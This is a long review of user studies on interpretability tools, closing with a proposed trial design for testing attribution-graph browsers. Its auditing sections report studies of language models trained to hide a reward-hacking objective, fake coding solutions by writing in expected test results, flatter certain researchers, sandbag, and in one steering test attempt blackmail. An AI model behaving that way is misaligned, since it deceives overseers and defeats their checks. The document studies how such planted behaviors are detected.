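In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict what activates units in an image classifier from the mid-2010s. Researchers often explained these units with synthetic images, generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Ten participants saw either synthetic images or ordinary photographs that strongly activated a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs. Without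 either kind of image, they were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a baseline for the synthetic images. Participants were also faster with photographs and more often very sure of their correct answers. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew the technology did no better than those who didn't. The results are mildly encouraging for graph browsers, which also explain features with real examples.

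People can often recognize which images activate a unit without knowing which part of the image matters. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, someone who thinks it detects dogs' faces will usually choose the right image, because most photographs of dogs' faces show the eyes. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether people could tell which part mattered. The 323 online participants and two of the researchers saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose which copy would activate the unit more.

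Participants were right about 68 percent of the time with synthetic images and 66 to 67 percent with the other kinds of reference image, including photographs. Participants without reference images were right 60 percent of the time, possibly because they guessed that covering the main object would matter most. The synthetic images therefore added only about 8 points over having no reference images, compared with about 18 points over random guessing.

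*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the 2020 task on 767 units from nine image models, with more than 1,900 participants and 130,000 responses. Accuracy with photographs was about 80 percent, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than the oldest. These results come from the easy version of the task, in which the two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection.

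The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by choosing photographs with somewhat less extreme activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the explanations were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images. People had learned to recognize a unit's most extreme examples without learning much about its general behavior. People who use graph browsers also see mostly the strongest examples, so they could have the same problem when a feature is only moderately active.

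### From human predictions to automatic ones

These experiments tested small classifiers and older image models, and most of them concerned one unit or one decision at a time. Attribution graphs of language models contain hundreds of features that people also have to relate to each other. The design of the tests is still useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation in the same way:

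explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The survey also proposes using Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic to measure how closely people agree about what an explanation means, though they could agree on a wrong interpretation.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing people on all of the roughly 7,000 units in their oldest model would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automatic measures that match human judgments. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses automatic scores for qualities such as how clearly the examples of a concept share a theme, with user studies to check the scores against people's perceptions.

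Other researchers replace the people in prediction tests with a second AI model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model with the same architecture as the original to predict the original's outputs, and measures how much the explanations help. It defends this method by citing earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's evaluations of how useful an explanation is. But Hase and Bansal's results show that these evaluations may be wrong.

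*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model used in this way can answer without using the explanation. For example, it could predict "Austin" for the Dallas prompt from its own knowledge. The paper cites Limpijankit and colleagues (2025), who found that explanations helped more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones. If this also applies to attribution graphs, questions about state capitals are poorly suited to showing a benefit.

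### Finding a planted flaw

In a fault-finding test, investigators look for a flaw that the experimenters have trained into a model. The investigators don't know what to look for, which makes the test closer to what safety researchers want from interpretability than a prediction test is. The experimenters can also check the answers against the known flaw, as in the studies that plant a known truth in data.

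In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks a high score in training instead of doing what its developers intended. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do, and three found the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports this result and credits the study with some techniques that need no access to the model's internals. In one, investigators get the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal what it has learned to hide when replying as the assistant.

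Three successes in four attempts show that people can find a hidden objective, but measuring how much interpretability tools contributed would require many teams that differed only in whether they had the tools. Such studies are hard to repeat because participants can't search for the same flaw again once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as needed. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Another faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The versions also differed in how the researchers had taught them the behavior and trained them not to confess.

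The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each session it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It attempted each combination of model and tool 16 times. The main results across all the models were:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
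| A helper that gets the model to write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes many opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examined the model's internals. The five that did, including honesty steering, raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by about 4 points on the models with the more robust training against confession. Honesty steering did harm partly because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

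Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features much like those in an attribution graph, helped little overall. They did help with one behavior, a bias against AI regulation. In one version of the model, the investigator found this bias in one of 16 attempts using only chat and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder, which revealed features about AI governance. But the investigator found it in 15 of 16 attempts with two of the tools that work from outside the model.

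For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. These features were relevant evidence, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A graph browser could fail in the same way if it displayed the right features to a reader who didn't know how to interpret them.

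The investigator also neglected tools that could have helped. In two-thirds of the attempts where plain text completion was available, it never used it, and its success rate with that tool was about the same as with chat alone. When a helper made the same basic technique easier to use by writing the texts, it gave the best result in the study.

The scoring is generous because an attempt succeeds if any of the ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. Asking for a single best guess and its probability would be more informative.

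Sheshadri and colleagues' results may also not apply to people or to other AI investigators. A person might recognize a clue the AI missed, or tire and read far fewer features. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the tool-to-agent gap may narrow as AI investigators become more capable. They also note that in tests by Taylor and colleagues (2025), access from the outside wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. The value of looking inside a model probably depends on the flaw, so a test with a single planted flaw is weak evidence of a tool's general value.

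### What it takes to read an attribution graph

None of the tools in *AuditBench* was an attribution graph, and there is much less published evidence on reading these graphs. Patel and colleagues took their estimate of one to two hours per graph from Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, estimate about two hours for an experienced reader, citing a panel discussion that included two of the method's developers. Both figures appear to be estimates from experience, not timings of a sample of readers, and neither comes with a measure of how often the resulting interpretation was correct.

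Readers can also spend this time on graphs that turn out to be uninformative. The published examples are a selection. Patel and colleagues searched 1,000 Wikipedia graphs and, besides the one with the river features, found only one that they judged interesting. In that graph, the model was about to name an Academy Award, and there was a separate group of features for each of several possible categories, such as animation and documentary. But they examined only ten graphs by hand, and a person might have found some of the other 990 interesting too.

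*DifFRACT* traces an image generator. The researchers inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, examining 50 to 100 nodes in each. They kept the graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention succeeded. This is a good rule because keeping only the successes would make the graphs look more reliable than they are.

The same team also tested its interventions in ten experiments, in which people compared an original image with an altered one and answered a fixed question without knowing which was which. In the five experiments with three raters, pairs of raters agreed well (a kappa of 0.71 to 0.80). This is strong evidence that the interventions changed the images in the way the raters described. The experiments did not test whether someone else reading the same graphs would have predicted those changes.

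### Whether automatic labels are as good as human ones

Automatic grouping and labeling could save readers most of the two hours. Evaluations of systems that do this have compared them with people, but mostly on how well a language model can use the labels.

Patel and colleagues compared their automatic feature groups with human-made groups on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and tried to pick out the one feature, among ten, that belonged to the group. It succeeded 67 percent of the time with human-made groups and 81 percent with automatic groups of similar size. In the other test, it tried to identify which five of ten passages activated a feature in the group, and it scored about 82 percent with both kinds of group.

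The first test favors the automatic groups because the language model in the test had to match the same written descriptions that the program had used to sort the features. People may group features for reasons that the descriptions don't mention, such as their position in the graph. The second test is fairer, and it suggests that the automatic groups are about as coherent as the human ones. Coherent groups can still miss important details. Patel and colleagues found that, for arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the model's known internal steps.

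*ADAG* reports a similar comparison of labels for eight groups of neurons in a graph of the Dallas prompt. An expert and a language model each wrote labels describing what activates each group and how the group affects the output. A second language model then used the labels to predict the measured values. For activation, the predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.78 using the expert's labels and 0.77 using the first model's. For effects on the output, the correlations were 0.65 using the expert's labels and 0.81 using the first model's.

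The automatic descriptions had an advantage here too, because the system wrote 20 candidates for each group and kept the one with the best score. A fairer comparison would choose the best candidate using one set of prompts and score it on another. Even then, a description that helps a language model predict numbers might not help a person.

Birardi and Paulo raise a more basic doubt about such scores. They cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that automatic scores for feature labels can be similar for a trained language model and for one with random settings, which has learned nothing. A high score may therefore show only that a label fits the text that activates a feature, not that the feature plays a part in any learned behavior.

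### Testing labels by changing the model

Birardi and Paulo's own method, probe prompting, labels a feature by checking where it is active across several related prompts. For example, one feature was active at the word "is" on the Dallas prompt. On the other prompts it was active at various small words, such as "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital". The program therefore labeled it as a feature that prompts the model to say "capital", whereas a reader who saw only the Dallas prompt might have concluded that it detects the word "is". The program assigns labels by fixed rules, so a researcher can check how it reached each one.

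To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. They started with a prompt about a city in another state, suppressed the features for that state, and amplified the features for Texas. If the labels are right, the model should now answer "Austin". The results for the 49 other states were:

| Features changed | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 |
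| Human-made groups | 38 of 49 |
| The most influential features, whatever their label | 6 of 49 |
| Random features from the same layers | 0 of 49 |

This is much better evidence than a language model's score, because the labels predicted a specific new answer and the model usually gave it. The comparison with people is less informative because human-made groups existed only for the Dallas graph, so the "human" swaps still used automatic groups for the other state. Birardi and Paulo also tried several combinations of groups and strengths for each swap, and counted the swap as a success if any worked. The random features had the same number of chances, so this doesn't explain the gap between them and the labeled groups, but a reader who tried only one combination would succeed less often.

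The method worked less well on some other subjects. It succeeded for 73 percent of all pairs of states and 78 percent of pairs of book characters, but only 42 percent of pairs of products and 19 percent of pairs of paintings. There were no human-made groups for book characters, products or paintings, so it is unclear whether the labels, the graphs or the underlying features caused the failures.

Birardi and Paulo also found that in three of the four subjects, changing random features reduced the original answer's probability more than changing the labeled ones did. So someone who suppresses a group called "Texas" and sees "Austin" become less likely has learned little, because many other changes to the model might have had the same effect. Predicting which answer will replace "Austin" is a harder test.

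### When a group matters but its label misleads

An intervention can confirm that a group of features matters while its label gives a reader the wrong idea. The results in *ADAG* include a clear example. The researchers studied a prompt in which an impatient user has five pills left over and can't remember which to take next. The model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, gave harmful medical advice in 28 percent of its replies. The researchers grouped the neurons involved, labeled the groups automatically, and then either switched each group off or doubled its activity. The table shows how often the replies were harmful:

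| Automatic label | Group switched off | Group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |

A reader who saw only the labels would probably expect harmful advice to become more common when the researchers switched off the group labeled "pills safety redirect", and it did. But the labels would probably mislead the reader about two other groups. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled its rate. The researchers suspect that "urgent medication reminders" is mainly responsible for following instructions in general, which its label doesn't suggest.

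Each figure comes from only 50 replies, but the largest differences are far too big to be due to chance. The short labels summarize longer descriptions, and a person who read those and examined the graph might have made better predictions. The study doesn't show whether they would, because it tested the groups' effects but not readers' predictions of them.

More complete graphs may not solve this problem. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's program put 458 features into eight groups, while the human-made version had 21 features in five groups. The automatic groups accounted for more of what the model does, carrying 53 percent of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 30 percent for the human-made ones. But a reader can check 21 features by hand and would have to take most of the 458 on trust.

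Developers of graph browsers have also focused on whether the software works. *CLT-Forge* includes a browser for exploring and grouping features. Draye and colleagues tested how accurately the software reproduces a model's behavior and how well it scales to larger models, but they did not report a user study. A limited literature search found no controlled trial comparing how well people understand a model with and without a graph browser, or with two different browsers.

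## How to test whether a graph browser improves understanding

A small team could run such a trial with about 18 researchers, a dozen prompts and an open model. The design proposed below combines published methods, but nobody appears to have run it in full. The open library for producing attribution graphs already supports small models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, according to Neuronpedia, which hosts a graph browser.

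### The procedure

Each participant studies 12 prompts, four in each of three conditions: the browser with the real graph, the browser with a graph whose edges the team has scrambled, and one other comparison, such as a plain ranked list of features. The trial has five steps:

1. The team chooses the prompts, runs all the interventions it will ask about, and tries the procedure on a few people. It then publishes its plan, including which comparison matters most and how large a gain would be worth having.
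2. Each participant gets an hour of training on the displays, using practice prompts.
3. The participant explores each prompt for 20 minutes and writes down what they conclude.
4. The software closes the display. Using only their notes, the participant spends about eight minutes predicting the results of ten interventions, with a probability for each answer.
5. Two weeks later, the participant answers new questions about the same prompts for 40 minutes, without any display. Nobody learns their results before then.

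This takes a little over seven hours per person, spread over several days. At $150 an hour, 18 people would cost about $20,000.

The three conditions can come in six orders. The team also divides the prompts into three sets of four and rotates the sets through the conditions, so that no condition always gets the easiest prompts. Six orders and three rotations make 18 combinations, one for each participant. Every prompt is new to the participant because people in the LITE study found less each time they returned to the same data.

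The team should assign the prompts instead of letting participants bring their own. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked software developers to submit tasks and then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks in the no-AI condition. Researchers who like a browser could easily hold back prompts in the same way.

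Someone outside the browser's development team should write the test questions. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a small study of a tool for exploring research literature, did this to avoid favoring its own interface.

### What to compare the browser with

Whether a tool appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced a model. People with saliency maps tended to do better than random guessing, but usually did worse than people with other kinds of explanation, such as similar example images.

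A static figure shows the same graph, already pruned and grouped, without interaction. If readers do no better with the browser than with the figure, then the browser's filters, searches and grouping tools aren't adding much for these prompts. The person who draws the figure should not know the test questions. Even so, a good figure contains an expert's interpretation, so a tie could also mean that readers do as well with someone else's groups as with their own.

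The ranked list shows the features in order of their influence on the output, with the passages that activate each one. It takes almost no work to build and may be hard to outperform. In one *DifFRACT* experiment, the researchers tried to change the color of an object in a generated image. They got the requested color in 82 percent of cases with the graph and 77 percent with co-activation, a simpler baseline. They destroyed the object in 14 percent of cases with the graph and 22 percent with co-activation. One person labeled the images.

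The study should include a comparison group that uses an AI assistant without the browser, since this resembles how many researchers would otherwise work. The team should give the assistant the same graph as a data file, so that only the means of access differs. It should also test the assistant alone on the same questions. If the assistant scores 70 percent alone and people with the browser score 62 percent, the builder has to explain what the people add. In the saliency-map review, people with the maps usually did no better than the AI alone.

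An 18-person trial can include only one of these three alongside the scrambled graph. The ranked list is a sensible first choice, unless the browser's intended users already rely on an assistant.

### The scrambled graph

People may study harder when they have an impressive display, or feel surer because they have seen an explanation, whatever it contains. To control for these effects, a comparison group can use a graph with false connections, which gives them the same display and the same work. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies used a baseline with no explanation, and reported a proposal to use uninformative ("placebic") explanations instead. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that nearly any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy people more than no explanation.

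There are several precedents, though none used an attribution graph. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people learn to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security benefits. One group practiced with useful explanations, another with explanations that added no information, and a third with none. In a test without explanations, the group that had practiced with useful ones made smaller errors than the group given uninformative ones, although the two groups were equally satisfied.

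Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used heat maps that had nothing to do with the model as their control. Participants learned to predict how image classifiers would label new photographs. The table shows their accuracy in the last of three tests:

| What the classifier told apart | No explanation | Unrelated heat map | Grad-CAM, a real explanation |
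|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% |

Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. That conclusion fits their results for foxes but not for leaves. Still, false information might do harm, so a browser could beat the scrambled graph without being helpful itself. The trial therefore also needs to compare the browser with the ranked list.

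Real explanations don't always help people more than false ones. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed ages from photographs with the help of normal, random or misleading saliency maps. According to the saliency-map review, people were as accurate with the distorted maps as with the normal ones.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge how large the error was in forecasts of a household's electricity use. The models were right 45.0 percent of the time without a written explanation, 47.9 percent with the real explanation and 45.8 percent with one swapped in from a different forecast. Their average confidence in these three conditions was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raised confidence regardless of its content. The evidence for this is thin, because swapped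 explanations raised confidence by only 0.09 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

The team can make a fake attribution graph by keeping the nodes of a real one and rewiring its edges. Swapping in a whole graph from another prompt would be too obvious, since each graph contains the words of its own prompt. Suppose one edge runs from A to C and another from B to D. The program replaces them with edges from A to D and from B to C, provided both still run forward through the model and the text. It repeats this thousands of times. Every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges. Each edge's value stays with the node it runs into, so every node's incoming values add up to the same total as before. The browser has to recalculate any influence scores it displays, or the scores will reveal the real structure.

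Birardi and Paulo took similar care with their random features, matching the number in each layer to the labeled set. Such care matters because a poor imitation is easy to spot, a problem that Koonchanok and colleagues point out for the lineup protocol. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) describes this protocol, in which an observer tries to pick out the plot of real data from among plots of simulated data. The team can check its scrambling in a similar way, by showing pilot participants one real graph and four scrambled ones with all the labels hidden. If many more than one in five pick the real graph, the scrambling has left visible traces.

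People should learn nothing about how features affect each other from a graph with scrambled edges, but its labels are still true. A reader who sees a group of Texas features can guess that they matter for "Austin" without looking at any edges. Comparing the real graph with the scrambled one therefore measures what the real edges add. Measuring what the labels add would require shuffling them too.

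Participants also shouldn't know which graph is real. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) tested whether merely describing a system as adaptive AI changes people's expectations and their ratings of their own performance. The team can tell participants at the start that some displays contain inaccurate information, and identify those displays after the retest.

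### What to measure

The main outcome is how accurately participants predict the effects of interventions they have not seen. The browser can let them run other interventions, but it has to block the ones used in the test. Colin and colleagues also removed the explanations before testing, because participants could get a perfect score without learning anything if an explanation revealed the model's answer.

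Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, provide a good template for the test questions. They asked a language model for the color of grass and found two active features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other, which mainly represented web page color codes, had no effect. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, each with only one feature that changed the answer.

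A test could have participants predict which of four similar-looking interventions will change the model's answer, whether suppressing a given group will change it, and what the new answer will be. Some interventions should have no effect, so that participants can't score well by always predicting a change. The team should also try the questions on people who have seen only the prompts, and drop any question that most of these people answer correctly.

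Participants give the probability that each of their answers is correct, and the team uses these probabilities to calculate overconfidence and the Brier score. The retest shows how much participants still understand and whether their confidence has declined along with their understanding.

Three of the 12 prompts, one in each condition, use a copy of the model with a planted mechanism. For example, the team could train a copy to name a state's largest city instead of its capital whenever the prompt mentions a river. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas, on the Trinity River, is", this copy answers "Houston". Participants give their best explanation and estimate the probability that it is right. Each person has only one chance per condition, so this measure can detect only large differences between conditions. If nine of 18 people found the mechanism with the browser and five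 of 18 with the list, the gap could easily be due to chance.

The last outcome comes from the claims participants wrote as they explored. Participants label each claim as a description of the display, a hunch or a firm conclusion. Two coders who don't know which condition a participant was in decide which claims an intervention can test. The team then runs those interventions and reports correct, incorrect and untestable claims separately. Firm conclusions about connections in the scrambled graphs are especially informative because they show how readily people construct explanations from false edges.

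### What the builder should conclude

Suppose the trial gives these invented results:

| Condition | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Browser, real graph | 62% | 80% | 18 points |
| Browser, scrambled edges | 59% | 78% | 19 points |

The builder should conclude that the browser made people much more confident, but that there isn't good evidence it made them more accurate. With 18 people and a standard deviation of 15 points in their individual differences, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 2-point gain in accuracy runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 9, so the browser could still have a modest benefit. If confidence differences vary by the same amount, the interval for the 15-point rise in confidence is about 8 to 22 points, clearly above zero.

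The scrambled graph raised confidence almost as much as the real one, so most of the rise probably came from the display rather than from true information about the model. The builder shouldn't advertise the browser as improving understanding, or recommend it for safety decisions that depend on people knowing when they might be wrong. A reasonable next step is to have users enter a prediction before the browser shows the result of any intervention, then rerun the trial with new prompts.

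If accuracy had risen to 72 percent and confidence to 75 percent with the real graph, overconfidence would have fallen to 3 points, and the builder could claim a real improvement on these prompts. But if accuracy had also reached 72 percent with the scrambled graph, the edges would not have caused the improvement. The builder would then look at other features that the browser has and the list lacks, such as grouping.

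### How many people the trial needs

Each person uses both displays, so the analysis takes each person's accuracy with the browser minus their accuracy with the comparison. The number of people needed is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of those differences and δ is the smallest gain the team wants to detect. For a 5 percent significance level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80 percent power, z₂ is 0.84. With a σ of 15 points, detecting a 10-point gain takes 7.85 × 225 / 100, or about 18 people, and detecting a 5-point gain takes 7.85 × 225 / 25, or about 71. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed for small groups, and a more exact calculation adds about two people to each figure. Recruiting 24 people would be enough to detect a 10-point gain even with a few dropouts.

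The 15-point figure is a plausible assumption. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) had people predict an image classifier's output. Their accuracy averaged 60.7 percent with saliency maps and 55.1 percent without, with standard deviations of about 11 points. If each person's two scores were unrelated, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 15 points. It would be smaller if people who did well with one display also did well with the other.

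Asking more questions also reduces the noise in the results. If accuracy is about 60 percent and each condition has *k* independent questions, luck alone gives the differences a standard deviation of √(0.48/*k*), or 11 points for the 40 questions proposed here. If the browser's true benefit also varies between people by 10 points, the total standard deviation is about 15 points. With only ten questions per condition, luck would contribute 22 points, and the trial would need about 46 people to detect the same 10-point gain. Questions about the same prompt aren't fully independent, so adding prompts helps more than adding questions about the same prompts.

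### When there are too few experts

Few people read attribution graphs regularly, and a team may find only six who are willing to take part. Under the same assumptions, a test with six people could reliably detect only a gain of about 17 points or more.

Giving each expert more prompts helps up to a point. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with just 16 developers but 246 tasks. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards estimated that it had made them 20 percent faster. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026, but the newer data are unreliable because developers held back some tasks. The earlier trial still shows that a few experts can provide useful evidence.

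In the proposed trial, doubling the prompts would cut the number of people needed to detect a 10-point gain from 18 to about 13. Even with unlimited prompts, the trial would need about eight people, because the browser may help some people more than others. Several laboratories could instead run the same trial with the same prompts and combine their results. A team with only six experts should report each person's results and avoid general claims about experts.

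Trained novices can fill out the sample, but the team should analyze their results separately from those of experts. Only two studies in the saliency-map review compared people with different levels of AI expertise. In one, experts relied on the maps more when looking for bugs. In the other, which used a simple classification task, experts benefited no more than laypeople. Tests with novices can reveal confusing controls or misleading labels, but they may not show whether the browser helps experts. A browser that helps novices might only slow down someone who already knows which features to distrust.

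### Objections to the design

Predicting the effects of interventions is an imperfect test of understanding. A participant could learn that suppressing high-ranked features usually changes the answer, and score fairly well without knowing why. Another might understand the mechanism but misjudge how strongly an intervention will affect the model. Questions about which answer will replace the original are harder to answer with that rule alone, and participants' written claims show some of their reasoning. The test can also include a practical decision. Goel and colleagues looked for a feature worth monitoring among several related to desperation. Strengthening one of them led a model to attempt blackmail in a test scenario, while strengthening the others did not. Safety researchers want a browser to help them make similar choices.

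Planted mechanisms may be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model on a single new behavior could produce unusually distinct features. They could also be harder to find, if the imitation network was trained on the original model and represents the altered copy badly. Training a model to show a behavior also doesn't determine which mechanism produces it. The copy that answers "Houston" might respond to the word "Trinity" and not to rivers in general. The team has to check the mechanism with interventions before using it as an answer key, and should report planted and natural cases separately.

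An inaccurate graph can also mislead a careful reader. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies the kind of imitation network behind many attribution graphs, using a toy model whose steps the researchers knew. The imitation network could reproduce the toy model's behavior while replacing a chain of steps with direct links from input to output. A Dallas graph with this fault would connect "Dallas" straight to "Austin" and omit Texas, even if the model used Texas as a step. The 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no dedicated audit of how faithful attribution graphs are.

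The answer key has to come from interventions on the original model, not from the graph. The team can also calculate how well the graph predicts those interventions, for example by always choosing the lookalike that the graph shows as having the most influence on the output. If this rule gets 64 percent right and readers score 62 percent, they are already getting most of what the graph offers, and a better browser would help less than a better graph. Improving the browser would help more if readers scored 62 percent when the rule got 90 percent right.

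### A cheaper version for early prototypes

A builder with a rough prototype can learn a lot in a week. Six colleagues from outside the development team each study six prompts for 15 minutes apiece, three with the browser and three with the ranked list. They answer five intervention questions about each prompt and give a probability for each answer. The whole session takes each colleague about two hours. One of the browser prompts has scrambled edges, and the builder analyzes its results separately.

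This version can reveal serious problems. If colleagues draw the same firm conclusions from the scrambled graph as from real ones, or are 90 percent sure of answers that are mostly wrong, the builder can fix the display before paying 18 experts to use it. But this version can't establish that the browser works, since even a 20-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

The builder can also give the questions to a language model, along with the information the browser would show. Goel and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. On their scale, 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. The model scored 0.46 when it saw only the passages that activate each feature, and 0.38 when it also saw which later features each feature connects to. This result, which they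 present as preliminary, suggests that connections carry useful information, so a builder might also add them to the ranked list to make it a tougher comparison.

A language model's score measures the information in the graph, not the display, because the model doesn't have to find a node among hundreds, remember what it saw or decide when to stop looking. It could therefore do well with a browser that people can't use. But if a capable model does no better with the graph's connections than without them, the builder should check the graphs and the questions before recruiting participants.
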